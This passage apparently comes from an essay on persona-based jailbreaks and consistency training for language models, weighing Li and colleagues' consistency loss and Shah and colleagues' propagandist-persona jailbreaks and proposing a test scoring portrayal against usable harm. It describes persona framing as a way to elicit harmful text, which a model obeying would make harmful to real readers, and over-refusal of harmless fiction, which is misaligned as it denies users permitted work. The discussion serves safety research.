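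Li and colleagues' hypothesis allows for this, because it requires a safe answer, not a refusal. Their consistency loss is stricter because it pushes the character's answer towards the assistant's. If the assistant would have refused, the loss pushes the swindler towards refusing too, even where a vivid and harmless scene was possible.

The difference matters most for requests whose meaning depends on the fiction. A model could reasonably refuse to write a threatening letter when given no context, but in a detective story the same letter is part of the plot. If the model refuses the request without context, consistency training on that example would teach it to refuse the fictional version too. Such training should therefore use requests that are harmful in any setting, and someone has to decide which requests those are.

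Some questions in Shah and colleagues' jailbreaks were harmless until the model answered them as a propagandist. A model trained to refuse equally often with or without a persona would hardly ever refuse these questions, even when playing the propagandist. Leaving out the harmful part may not work either when the words themselves are harmful, as in propaganda or abuse of a minority. A fictional demagogue's persuasive speech can also persuade real readers. A developer might still let the model write such a speech as a short passage that other characters answer, but have it refuse to write fifty versions ready for posting. That decision depends on how the text is likely to be used, and no persona-invariant rule can account for that.

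A fair test of invariance training would score each answer for both how well it portrays the character and how much usable harm it contains. It would use the same villains in harmless scenes and in scenes with a harmful request, with the character described in text in some trials and shown in an image in others. Training that lowered the harm score without changing the portrayal score would answer the objection. If both scores fell, the model would have learned to avoid villains.
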